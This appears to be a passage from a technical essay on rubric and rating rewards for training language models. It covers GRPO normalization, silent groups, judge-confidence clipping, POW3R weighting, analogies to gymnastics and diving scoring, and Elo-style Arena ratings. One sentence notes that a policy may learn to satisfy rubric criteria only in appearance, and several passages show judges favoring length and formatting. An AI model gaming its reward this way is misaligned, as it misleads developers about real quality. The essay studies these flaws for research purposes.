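Dropping the division also doesn't make the judge more accurate. In the table above, noise makes up 94% of the variance in the last group with or without the division. Dropping it only reduces that group's influence relative to groups with more reliable rewards, and if rewards bunch on every prompt at once, there are no such groups. Dropping the division may then change very little for the many developers who train with Adam, an optimizer that largely cancels overall changes in the size of updates.

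### When a group goes silent

No choice of denominator helps when all rewards in a group are equal. Bay and Yearick call such a group silent. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is silent with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

One study used Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44% of groups of 8 responses would give no learning signal, as would 17% of groups of 64. In its simulation, the share rose toward 100% as the policy mastered the prompts.

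Rubrics stop providing a training signal later, because every answer in a group has to get the same total. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and the policy meets each one 99% of the time, independently of the others. Only about 4% of groups of 16 will consist entirely of perfect answers. If the policy meets each criterion 99.9% of the time, about 73% will. Between these two points is a long period in which most groups contain only a few unmet criteria, and the curve turns the small differences in score into full-size advantages. Even if every answer were perfect, a judge that wrongly marks criteria unmet 1% of the time could produce different totals within 96% of groups, so training would continue with only the judge's errors to learn from.

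How often a prompt contributes to training can also matter more than the size of its updates. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), prompts classed as unlearnable contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts. When they did contribute, dividing by the group's standard deviation magnified their rewards only about 17% more than those of easy prompts.

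DAPO discards groups whose answers all get the same reward and samples other prompts until it has enough groups with differing rewards. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, it learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. When a prompt's rubric is saturated, DAPO therefore trains on other prompts instead of improving the answers to that one. To keep improving those answers, the developer needs new criteria, which a later section covers.

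The groups that remain are also unrepresentative. If a policy is right 95% of the time, 66% of groups of eight answers contain no mistakes and drop out. The remaining groups average only 85% correct, so a correct answer looks further above the policy's average than it is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the advantages but doesn't remove this kind of bias.

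### Using the judge's confidence

A judge's confidence in each verdict can often break ties that yes-or-no verdicts leave. One measure of confidence is the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no," which is positive when the judge gives a higher probability to the answer meeting the criterion. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, using groups of answers whose correct order depended on how many criteria each answer met. With the small model Mistral-7B as the judge, averaging these scores put 75.3% of the groups in exactly the right order. Counting yes-or-no verdicts did so for only 31.4%, largely because it produced many ties.

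These scores create a new problem, because judges are more decisive about some criteria than others. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's reward gain as

$$\Delta_k=\mathbb{E}[D_k\mid\text{met}]-\mathbb{E}[D_k\mid\text{unmet}]$$

where $D_k$ is the judge's score on criterion $k$. If one criterion has a gain of 30 and another a gain of 10, meeting the first adds three times as much to the reward, even if the developer gave both the same weight. This is reward gain imbalance.

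When Fan and colleagues rescaled each criterion so that all gains were equal, the share of groups in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. They did the rescaling with the correct verdicts, which a developer wouldn't normally have. A criterion with a small gain is often hard for the judge to assess, and dividing by that gain magnifies the judge's errors on it, just as GRPO's division magnifies noise in a bunched group.

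They therefore limit extreme scores instead of rescaling each criterion. Their method, Dual-Center Clipping, pools all the scores in a group, across answers and criteria, and splits them into a low and a high cluster. It then takes the median of each cluster and moves any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. In this example, answer X meets two criteria and answer Y meets one:

| Answer | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average | Average after clipping |
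|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 7 | −25 | −3.3 | 3 |
| Y | −6 | −5 | 24 | 4.3 | −1 |

The low cluster is −25, −6 and −5 (median −6), and the high cluster is 7, 8 and 24 (median 8). Before clipping, Y is ahead because of the judge's certainty about the third criterion. After clipping, no criterion can make a difference of more than 14 points, and X wins.

Clipping raised the share of groups in the right order from 75.3% to 77.2%. With a stronger judge (Qwen3.6-27B) and a harder set of answers, it raised the share from 37.0% to 42.1%. But on a separate test set, the stronger judge did slightly better without clipping (81.6% compared with 81.0%).

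Clipping made a larger difference in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing tasks that had 31 or 32 criteria each. Its score on WritingBench, a test of writing quality, rose from 43.3 to 52.2 with clipping and to 45.8 without it, averaged over three runs. They didn't train a model on yes-or-no verdicts, the usual rubric reward, so we can't tell whether clipped confidence scores work better.

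The ranking tests also measure quality by the number of criteria met, so they don't show whether the method can separate two answers that meet them all. If every answer in a group met all the criteria, the method would still find two clusters unless the scores were identical, and the reward would depend on how confident the judge was that each answer met them. GRPO would then scale up even small differences in reward to the usual size. A judge may be more confident because an answer meets a criterion more thoroughly, or only because the answer repeats the criterion's wording.

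### A curve with one candidate

An exam curve compares many people, but a GRPO group contains several attempts by one policy at one prompt. The advantages in a group average zero throughout training, so they don't show whether the policy is improving. NIH's percentiles at least compared new applications with those from two earlier rounds. Developers have to track progress another way, and the raw rubric reward becomes less useful for this as it approaches its maximum.

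The advantages also don't depend on whether the best attempt is any good. Four answers with rewards of 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08 get the same advantages as the bunched group in the first table. NIH's percentiles had a similar flaw when they gave every panel about the same share of the funding. Favoring the least bad answer still helps if the rewards are correct, but it doesn't correct a fault that all the answers share. If every answer to the bicarbonate question adds calcium to the infusion, even a veto doesn't discourage the mistake, because all the rewards are zero and so are all the advantages. If the rubric only deducts a point, the deduction lowers the group's average as much as each answer's reward, so the most complete of the dangerous answers still becomes more likely.

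Shared omissions have the same effect. In an exam with a thousand candidates, someone may notice that the stated base deficit of 40 is impossible, and a good examiner can rank that script first. Sixteen answers from one policy are much more alike. If none of them mentions the problem, grading on a curve cannot reward catching it, however accurate the judge is.

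## Difficulty scores with no upper limit

Grading on a curve can magnify small differences in score, but it can't separate answers that all have the maximum score. Gymnastics judges had the same problem until 2006, when the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) abolished the maximum. A routine now earns a difficulty score with no upper limit and a separate execution score out of 10.

RTÉ's 2008 report *New system puts perfection out of reach* dates the old limit of 10 to the 1920 Olympics. At the 2004 Games in Athens, the crowd held up the men's horizontal bar final for almost ten minutes until the judges changed Alexei Nemov's score. Nellie Kim, a former Olympic champion who helped write the new rules, said everyone could see that Nemov's routine was riskier and more interesting, but judges couldn't reward this under the limit of 10.

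FIG had for years been lowering the starting score to leave more points for difficulty under that maximum. A gymnast who met the basic requirements started from 9.4 points in the early 1990s and from 8.8 by 2004, and could earn the rest with difficult skills. But a gymnast who had already earned all the difficulty points gained nothing from a still harder skill. Adding a few harder criteria to a saturated rubric likewise helps only until a model meets those too.

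### How a routine gets its price

FIG's rulebook, the Code of Points, contains a table that gives every skill a letter, from A (0.1 points) to J (1.0). As NBC Olympics explains, two judges work out the difficulty score, which starts at zero. Only a woman's eight hardest skills count, or a man's ten, and each skill counts once. Six other judges start from 10 and deduct for errors, and the execution score is the average of the middle four marks. A woman's floor routine might add up like this:

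| Part of the score | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hardest skills (G, F, two Es, three Ds, C) | 0.7 + 0.6 + 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Four required types of skill | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Two bonuses for linking skills | 2 × 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Difficulty** | | **6.0** |
| **Execution** | 10 − 1.6 | **8.4** |
| **Total** | | **14.4** |

Replacing the C skill with an H would add 0.5, enough to offset the deduction for one large error. The deduction for a fall is 1.0, so two upgrades of that size would offset it.

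The score still has a ceiling at any given time, because eight J skills are worth 8.0 and no skill can score above the top of the table. The score is open-ended only because FIG keeps extending the table. Before the reform, the letters stopped at "Super E." FIG updates the Code every Olympic cycle, according to Gymnastics Results' *The Code of Points*, and adds skills between updates. For example, FIG's *Newsletter* (2026) for women's gymnastics includes the new elements of 2025. A gymnast submits a new skill before the competition, and a technical committee sets its value. Its members have to recognize how hard the skill is, but they don't have to be able to do it.

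### Falls and dangerous skills

Difficulty can outweigh a serious mistake. Vanessa Ferrari of Italy won the women's all-around final at the 2006 world championships despite falling off the beam. Gymnastics Results' *30th World Championships* gives her total as 61.025, against 60.750 for Jana Bieger of the United States, who didn't fall. The Romanian coach Nicolae Forminte called this laughable and told reporters that no gymnast had ever won the world title after a fall, according to Reuters' *Romania coach fumes at Ferrari victory* (2006).

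Ferrari gained only 0.125 points on Bieger with the difficult floor routine that some accounts credit for her win. She lost 0.4 on beam and gained 0.475 on the uneven bars and 0.075 on vault. These figures combine difficulty and execution, so they don't show which of the two won her the title. The old system also allowed such results, since Paul Hamm won the men's Olympic all-around in 2004 despite a fall on vault.

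The 2008 Olympic vault final is a clearer case. Cheng Fei of China fell on her second vault and still finished ahead of Alicia Sacramone, an American who had been in line for a medal. FloGymnastics' *2008 Olympics* puts Cheng's difficulty at 13.0 and Sacramone's at 12.1.

Critics also feared that gymnasts would chase points with skills they couldn't control. Kim replied that stricter deductions would make a simpler skill, done perfectly, the smarter choice. FIG has also used difficulty values to discourage dangerous skills. In 2019 it rated Simone Biles's new beam dismount, with two somersaults and two twists, an H, one letter above any other women's beam skill, but Biles and USA Gymnastics thought it deserved more. Vyas (2019), in *Gymnastics governing body defends Biles dismount grading US unhappy*, quotes FIG's explanation that such dismounts carry added risk, including a possible landing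 on the neck. AP's *Gymnastics body says risk affected Biles dismount grading* adds that FIG sometimes lowers the value of risky skills to make safer ones more attractive. So a skill's value reflects both its difficulty and what FIG wants gymnasts to attempt.

### Skating, diving and climbing

Figure skating dropped its maximum score of 6.0 after a judging scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics. The old system used each judge's marks only to rank the skaters, and determined the result from those rankings. The new system assigns a point value to every jump and spin. On the scale that took effect in 2018, a triple Axel was worth 8 points and a quadruple Axel 12.5, and judges could raise or lower each value by up to half based on execution.

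Diving multiplies difficulty by execution. A formula computes the difficulty from the number of somersaults and twists, the body position, the approach and the entry. Seven judges give marks out of 10, and the score is the difficulty multiplied by the sum of the middle three marks. A dive of difficulty 3.8 with three 7s scores 79.8, slightly less than a dive of difficulty 3.0 with three 9s, which scores 81. A completely failed dive scores zero however hard it was, whereas a gymnast who falls usually keeps the credit for the skills she completed.

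Climbers grade routes themselves, without a committee. The first person to climb a route proposes a grade, and those who repeat it agree or argue for another. In 2020 Alexander Megos proposed 9c for Bibliographie, a route in France, which would have made it one of the two hardest in the world. Stefano Ghisolfi repeated it a year later and suggested 9b+, and the lower grade has stood. This method depends on other people being good enough to climb the route.

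### Weights that follow the policy's failures

A rubric's weights reflect how important each criterion is, not how hard it is to meet. For example, telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance is essential but takes no special skill. In the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, the nearest thing to credit for difficulty is the "optional" label, which covers style and extra depth and carries the lowest weight. Even these extras come from a fixed list, so an answer that includes them all earns no credit for adding more.

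Some developers adjust the weights during training according to how many of the policy's answers meet each criterion. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) first tested ordinary rubrics on answers sampled from two models on 1,300 prompts. Within each category of criteria, 45–51% of the weight went to criteria that either every answer or no answer met, so that weight did not help distinguish the answers. A criterion's weight was essentially unrelated to how much the answers differed on it.

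Their method, POW3R, multiplies each criterion's weight by a factor that moves gradually toward this target (leaving out a small constant):

$$\alpha_j=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\frac{\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}}{\bar g},\;0.67,\;1.5\right)$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of answers that meet criterion $j$, and the square root is the standard deviation of its yes-or-no verdicts. $\bar g$ is the weighted average of that standard deviation over the criteria in the same category, and "clip" keeps the result between 0.67 and 1.5. For a category with four equally weighted criteria, the targets would be:

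| Answers that meet the criterion (of 16) | POW3R's target factor | Share of answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.67 | 0% |
| 8 | 1.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.15 | 94% |
| 0 | 0.67 | 100% |

A difficulty score would keep rising down the table, as fewer answers meet the criterion. POW3R's factor peaks when half the answers meet a criterion, and it treats a criterion that no answer meets like one that every answer meets. This makes sense for training, because neither criterion can separate the answers, but it means that POW3R gives more weight to criteria on which the answers differ, not to harder ones.

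*MetaRubric* comes closer to weighting criteria by difficulty. It groups criteria that are equally serious and play the same role, measures how often the current policy fails each group, and shifts weight toward the groups with the highest failure rates. It uses groups because each criterion belongs to a single prompt, which provides too few failures to adjust that criterion's weight reliably.

The evidence for POW3R is mixed. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B improved from 28.0 to 32.7 with POW3R and to 29.6 with an ordinary weighted sum. The model reached 30.5 when every category had equal weight and nothing was adjusted during training, so part of the gain came from the equal weighting. Yazdani and colleagues found a smaller advantage of 0.9 points over the ordinary sum, averaged over four datasets.

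Tyagi also co-wrote *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which reports a less favorable result for POW3R. The team trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and had a stronger judge score its answers to a separate set of prompts. Late in training, the model scored 27.0 with POW3R and 28.2 with fixed weights, although the best scores during training were almost equal (31.0 and 31.2). One possible reason is that POW3R gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ, and these include some that the model is learning to satisfy only in appearance. With one run per method, the gap could also be due to chance.

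### Estimating difficulty from the wording

Yazdani and colleagues base their reward on standardized testing. They use a network to predict each criterion's difficulty from its text, where difficulty means how good an answer must be to have an even chance of meeting the criterion. The predictions correlated only moderately with actual difficulty (0.38 to 0.48), but a developer can make them before the policy attempts the task, much as FIG sets a skill's difficulty value before the competition.

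Testing models of this kind usually assume a logistic curve, under which difficulty doesn't affect the ranking of answers. Yazdani and colleagues use the normal curve instead, and then it can. If all criteria separate answers equally sharply, the ideal weight of a criterion for telling apart answers of nearly the same quality is proportional to

$$\frac{\phi(u)}{\Phi(u)\,[1-\Phi(u)]}$$

where $u$ is the answers' quality minus the criterion's difficulty, $\phi(u)$ is the height of the normal curve at $u$, and $\Phi(u)$ is the area to its left. The weight is lowest when a criterion is exactly at the answers' level, and about 50% higher when it is two units above or below. Meeting a very hard criterion therefore counts for more than meeting a middling one, but failing a very easy criterion also costs more. That would hurt the family physicians in the 1999 study of clinical exams, who skipped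 routine questions.

This reward beat the ordinary sum by 1.7 points with Qwen3.5-4B, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on the harder medical and science criteria. With Qwen3.5-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, overall scores were practically the same as with the ordinary sum.

### What the curve does to an uncapped total

None of these methods removes the maximum, since an answer that meets every criterion can't score any higher. A developer could remove it by letting the judge add points for achievements the rubric doesn't list. This would break ties among top-scoring answers, where most ties occur. When Chen and colleagues looked at groups in which all answers had the same reward, the answers had almost always met every criterion rather than failed them all.

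But GRPO then normalizes the rewards within each group. Suppose four answers meet a whole rubric, worth 22 points, and differ only in their extra points:

| Extra points | Advantages |
|---|---|
| Not counted | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 2, 8 | −0.76, −0.76, −0.15, 1.68 |
| 0, 0, 20, 80 | −0.76, −0.76, −0.15, 1.68 |
| 0, 0, 2, 80 | −0.60, −0.60, −0.54, 1.73 |

Multiplying all the extras by ten doesn't change the advantages. Raising only the best answer's extras from 8 to 80 increases its advantage just from 1.68 to 1.73. In a group of $G$ answers, an advantage can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 for four answers and 3.87 for 16. The 80 points mainly push the other three answers' advantages closer together, so training hardly favors the third answer over the first two.

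Removing the maximum can therefore change the order of the answers and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but the absolute size of the total is lost. A developer could preserve that size by not dividing by the standard deviation, but one inflated total could then dominate the training step.

Yang and colleagues prove that dividing every reward in the group by the same positive number likewise has no effect on the advantages, because the number cancels out. Tyagi and colleagues report that POW3R widened the spread of rewards within groups by 25–37%, but normalization removes any uniform widening. Only changes in the relative weights of criteria on which the answers differ, including shifts between categories, can affect the advantages.

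For the same reason, multiplying the reward by the task's difficulty, as in diving, would have no effect. All the answers in a group respond to the same task, so they share the multiplier and normalization cancels it. To make hard tasks count for more, the developer has to multiply the advantages after normalization or include hard tasks more often. Difficulty can affect the ranking within a group only if some answers attempt more than others. In the bicarbonate example, one answer could accept the stated base deficit of 40 while another does the harder work of checking it.

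### Paying for more material

An open list of achievements rewards the number of items. If the judge adds a point for every further correct and relevant remark, one answer would earn a single point for identifying the impossible base deficit, while another would earn ten for appending ten routine reminders about fluids, potassium and monitoring. Rubric rewards already tend to make answers longer, and training on such a list would probably add to this.

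Gymnastics avoids this by counting only the eight hardest skills in a routine but deducting points for mistakes anywhere in it. A developer could likewise count only the two best extras. If the correction is worth 5 points and each reminder 1, the answer with the correction would win by 5 to 2 instead of losing by 5 to 10. The judge should also deduct points for every extra that is wrong or useless.

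In medicine, it also seems better to multiply difficulty by execution, as diving does, than to add them. If a policy attempts a difficult recalculation and gets the dose badly wrong, adding the two scores would still reward the attempt, while multiplying them would give it little or no reward. FIG's handling of the Biles dismount could be useful too, since a developer may not want a policy to propose brilliant but risky treatments, even ones that a few experts could carry out safely.

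### Rare is not the same as difficult

All of this requires someone to decide that the correction is worth 5 and a reminder 1. Rarity among the policy's answers is an unreliable guide to these values, though it would be the easiest to use. An achievement can be rare because it is hard, because it is pointless, or because it is a mistake. Few answers to the bicarbonate question add calcium to the infusion, and adding it makes them worse. A climbing route may have had few ascents only because it is a long walk from the road.

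The judge's errors also make up a larger share of the credit when an achievement is rare. Suppose the judge never misses a real achievement but wrongly credits 2% of the answers without it. If half the answers contain the achievement, 98% of the credited answers deserve the credit, but if only 1% contain it, about a third do. Raising the weight of such a rare achievement would mostly reward answers that don't contain it. Yang and colleagues found that almost all of their training judge's mistakes were giving credit for criteria that a stronger judge marked as unmet.

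Rarity also depends on which policy writes the answers. Once a policy has mastered a skill, all its answers show it, so the skill's weight falls even if no other model or physician has it. POW3R's lower limit of 0.67 preserves part of the weight, which gives the policy some incentive to keep the skill.

### Skills that nobody has imagined

Sports officials can assign difficulty scores to some feats before anyone performs them. The quadruple Axel was in skating's scoring table for years before Ilia Malinin became the first to land one in competition, in 2022. Officials could score it in advance because it is a triple Axel with one more turn. Diving's formula similarly scores new combinations of familiar parts. But whoever wrote the bicarbonate rubric couldn't have assigned points in advance for correcting the base deficit, because they would have had to notice the error first.

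Like a gymnast, a policy could label parts of its answer as new. The judge would still have to assign them a difficulty value on the spot, with the same risk of overrating impressive nonsense as in an upward override. A slower method, borrowed from climbing, is to give the same prompt to several other strong models and count how many make the same correction. If few do, the correction is probably hard, though someone still has to verify that it is right.

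### Difficulty that other people have measured

Difficulty is easiest to establish when capable people have already tried a problem and failed. The mathematician Paul Erdős offered cash for solutions to problems he couldn't solve, from $25 to thousands of dollars depending on how hard he thought they were. In the 1970s he paid Endre Szemerédi $1,000 for proving a conjecture about evenly spaced numbers that had been open for almost 40 years. If a computer can check the proof, nobody has to judge the execution either, so the scores for difficulty and execution don't depend on how hard the problem is for the policy or on the judge's impression of the answer.

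The number of years a problem has been open is only a rough guide to its difficulty, because some old problems have simply received little attention. It also measures difficulty for people, and a model that can apply an obscure technique may solve the problem easily. If every attempt at an open problem fails, a yes-or-no check provides no training signal.

Most medical questions have no such history, but a developer could create one by having specialists answer them. In the Microsoft study described earlier, physicians missed the diagnosis in most of the complex cases, and their failure rate is a better measure of how hard those cases are than any policy's would be. The developer could likewise record how often specialists meet each criterion, then raise the weights of the ones they usually miss. If no specialist meets a criterion, the developer can't tell from the record whether it is too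 hard for them or they have good reason to ignore it.

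## Ratings earned in contests

Chess players earn their ratings by winning games, so nobody has to assign a value to each move, as gymnastics officials do for each skill. The usual rating system is named after Arpad Elo, who developed it around 1960. AI researchers now use similar ratings to rank language models, and sometimes to train them.

### How the rating works

The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will do against each other. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score is

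$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. After the game, A's new rating is

$$R_A'=R_A+K\,(S_A-E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is the actual result, and $K$ limits how much one game can change the rating. The International Chess Federation sets $K$ at 40 for newcomers and 10 for players who have reached 2400.

Suppose a player rated 1600 meets one rated 1800, with $K$ at 20. The weaker player's expected score is 0.24, so a win adds 15.2 points to that player's rating, a draw adds 5.2 and a loss subtracts 4.8.

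The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, with 400 points for every tenfold increase in the odds. Without draws, a player who wins a share $p$ of the games is ahead by

$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

points. Winning 75% of the time means odds of 3 to 1. The logarithm of 3 is 0.477, so the gap is 191 points.

| Win rate | Rating gap |
|---|---|
| 51% | 7 |
| 55% | 35 |
| 60% | 70 |
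| 75% | 191 |
| 90% | 382 |
| 99% | 798 |

The scale has no maximum because the expected score never quite reaches 1, so a win always adds something. A player who is 800 points ahead and has a $K$ of 10 gains only 0.1 points for a win and loses 9.9 for a defeat. If a player never loses, the rating mostly reflects how many games they have played, so measuring a very strong player requires opponents who sometimes win.

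### Rules and judges

Chess ratings remained meaningful after programs overtook people, because checkmate follows the same rules for everyone and no grandmaster has to understand a program's moves to know who won. The highest official rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while the best programs are rated above 3600 on computer chess lists. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the programs play in a separate pool.

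A contest between two essays or two medical answers has no such rule to end it. A judge picks the winner, so the rating depends on what the judge can recognize. Suppose a judge picks the better answer at most 75% of the time, however large the difference in quality. A model whose answers are always better would then win at most 75% of its matches, so no direct contest could show a rating gap above 191 points.

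The computed gap can still be larger if there are other opponents in between. Suppose version 2 of a policy always writes better answers than version 1, and version 3 always writes better answers than version 2. The judge prefers the newer version in 75% of matches, whichever two versions it compares. If the developer compares only neighboring versions, the computed gap between versions 1 and 3 is 382 points, which implies that version 3 would win 90% of matches against version 1. It would actually win only 75%. If the developer adds direct matches between versions 1 and 3, as many as for each neighboring pair, the fitted gap shrinks to 263 points. With ten versions and only neighboring matches, the gap between the first and the last would be about 1,718 points.

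Human voters don't seem to have been near such a limit in 2023 and 2024. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare language models. For models from different developers, the odds in direct votes between two models almost exactly matched the odds implied by their results against shared opponents, with a slope of 0.99 on the logarithmic scale.

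Consistent errors are worse than a limit on accuracy, because they can reverse the ranking. A judge that always overlooks the impossible base deficit may rate answer B above answer C, however many matches it judges.

For some kinds of open-ended work, developers can set up contests that don't need a judge. In *CodeClash* (2025), language models write programs that play games against each other in 15-round tournaments. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) rates automated research systems on nine measured objectives, including training time, where the lower value wins. Formal proofs don't need a judge either, because a computer can check them. Contest ratings can keep rising after the models surpass the people who set up the contest, though they only measure skill at that contest. A reply to a worried patient has no equivalent test that a computer can run in seconds.

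### What voters can tell apart

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-known ranking based on human votes. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad." The site originally updated ratings after each vote, as in chess. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), by LMSYS, which started the site, reports that these ratings varied considerably. Arena now calculates ratings from all the votes at once, which suits fixed models better because their ability, unlike a chess player's, doesn't change between contests.

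The strongest models have very similar ratings. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes, and the top 15 were within 34 points of each other. By the Elo formula, the leader would score about 55% against the model in fifteenth place and 51% against the one in second. Distinguishing 51% from an even split takes nearly 10,000 votes between the same two models.

Claude Opus 4.6 had 1503 points and the much newer Claude Fable 5.2 had 1502. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on that week's rankings, gives margins of error of 3 and 9 points, respectively. Arena calculates a model's best possible rank by counting the models whose score ranges, including the margin of error, are entirely above its own. By that rule, Opus 4.6 could be as high as third.

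One explanation is that everyday prompts are too easy to show what the newer models do better. Another is that voters can't recognize the better answer. We can't tell from the rankings how much each contributes, but the kind of task clearly matters. Fable 5.2 is first on Arena's web development board, where the top ten models span 81 points, compared with 26 on the main text board. Web development voters can try out a page and see whether it works. Harder subject matter alone doesn't have the same effect. In Arena's category for text prompts about software and IT, the top 15 models are within 22 points of each other.

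Voters also respond to style. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which compared ten models, the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. That win rate corresponds to a 164-point Elo advantage, although longer answers may also have been better in other ways.

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to separate the effects of style and substance on ratings. They added differences in length and formatting to the statistical model that produces the ratings, so that these features get their own scores. The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so a 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments) but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. Length had by far the largest effect of the style features, and controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini below most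 of the leading models of the time.

Such corrections can also remove real quality. Li and colleagues point out that a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better. In *RSI Arena*, controlling for style narrowed the range of ratings from 365 points to 208 but barely changed their correlation with the models' progress on benchmarks, which was 0.73 before and 0.72 after. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 decisive votes from a French government-backed arena, found that the effects of formatting, length and wording overlap, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

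The design of the contest can reduce the influence of length. In *SocialArena* (2026), annotators compared short role-playing answers using detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. The winning answer was the longer one only 51% of the time. The study made all these changes at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

Replacing the voters with a model can make the problem worse. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five model judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the judges chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average in a sample of 30 pairs. These rates correspond to an Elo advantage for formatting of 173 to 604 points with the four judges and about 49 points with the annotators. Even 49 points is more than the gap between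 first and fifteenth place on Arena's main board.

### Ratings as a way around a rubric's ceiling

Some benchmarks now use ratings because rubric scores no longer separate the best models. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 cases in science, finance, IT and safety. In each case, the model receives inconclusive evidence, such as the facts of an accident before anyone has explained it, and has to propose hypotheses worth investigating.

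A model judge scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and also compared proposals in pairs, using the same six qualities for both. It read each pair in both orders. In the scientific fields, 95–98% of the individual scores were 4 or higher. The models' ratings from the comparisons had a spread of 345 to 490 points, depending on the field.

Zhong and colleagues describe the rubric scores as compressed 430 to 725 times relative to the ratings. That figure comes from dividing rating points by rubric points, which are different units, so it doesn't show how much more information the ratings contain. The ratings should be judged by whether they rank the models correctly.

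The ratings seem to match expert opinion fairly well. Rankings based on 1,500 comparisons by human experts had a correlation of 0.90 with the judge's, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the correlation was only 0.53 in biomedicine, compared with 0.97 in finance. The experts' ranking wasn't compared with the rubric's, so the study doesn't establish that ratings match expert opinion better than rubric scores do.

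A second model judge agreed with the first on only 66% of individual matches but produced nearly the same overall ranking. Disagreements about single matches can average out over hundreds of cases. A reward for one answer isn't averaged this way, so a judge that is good enough to rank models may still be too unreliable to train them.

The most striking difference between the two methods' results was for a reference entry, which a model had reconstructed from the hypotheses in the original expert documents. It ranked first of 31 entries by rubric score but eighth by rating. The seven entries rated above it may have been better than the experts' ideas in ways the rubric couldn't measure, or the judge may have preferred how they presented their hypotheses. The two scores aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

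### Why old opponents have to stay

A rating is meaningful only relative to a pool of players. Adding 100 points to everyone's rating would not change any predictions, so whoever runs the system has to choose a reference point for the scale. *Auto-Research Arena* sets the average rating in each of its two pools to 1500, and therefore compares ratings only within a pool.

Suppose a pool has three models, rated 1400, 1500 and 1600, and a new model joins that is 300 points better than the best of them. To keep the average at 1500, every rating has to fall by 100, so the former leader drops from 1600 to 1500 without getting worse. If the pool always consists of a policy's latest few versions, the average rating stays at 1500 however much the policy improves, just as the advantages in a GRPO group always average zero.

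Fixing one model's rating helps, but adding redundant or biased players can distort the ratings even when some of them are fixed, according to *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

To measure progress over time, a developer therefore has to keep old opponents and continue to test new models against them. This is easier with models than with people, because a stored model doesn't age. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), chess-playing models each played 1,000 games against each of 11 weakened versions of the program Stockfish, whose approximate strengths were known. A range of opponents is important because a policy that beats its first version 99.9% of the time can't show much further progress against it.

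Judges can also change while the models stay the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes between models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The share also rose among people who kept voting, so stricter new voters can't fully explain the rise. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

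So voters raised their standard for an acceptable answer without changing their minds about which answer was better. A typical model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against one from May 2023, a gap of 220 points. The rejection rate alone would not have shown this progress, because voters rejected both answers about as often as before (20.6% of the time, compared with 19.4%).

Chen and colleagues removed most of this drift by using other unchanged models to estimate how much stricter voters had become each month. This reduced a model's average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. A developer who collects physicians' verdicts over several years could likewise include the same few old answers in every round, because if the physicians start to mark those answers lower, their standard has changed.

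### Training against one's own past

A rating can also serve as a reward. *Tournament of Prompts* (2025) uses Elo ratings to select better prompts, and lists earlier methods that used such ratings to train models. In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026), each new agent starts with a rating of 1600 and plays its parent and three random members of the pool, with a model judging every match. The ratings determine which agents become parents and are the only reward.

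A developer could do something similar with GRPO by comparing each of the policy's answers with one from an earlier version. The natural reward is the result minus the expected score, $S-E$, which gives more credit for beating a stronger opponent. If the policy is rated 1600, an answer that beats one from a version rated 1700 earns 0.64, compared with 0.36 if that version is rated 1500. But if every answer in the group faces the same opponent, $E$ is the same for all of them and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the ratings add nothing to a record of wins and losses.

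The standard rises with the policy, as it does with Writing-Zero's reference answers, but only if the opponents are recent. If the policy wins 99% of its matches against an old version of itself, about 85% of groups of 16 will contain only wins and provide no training signal.

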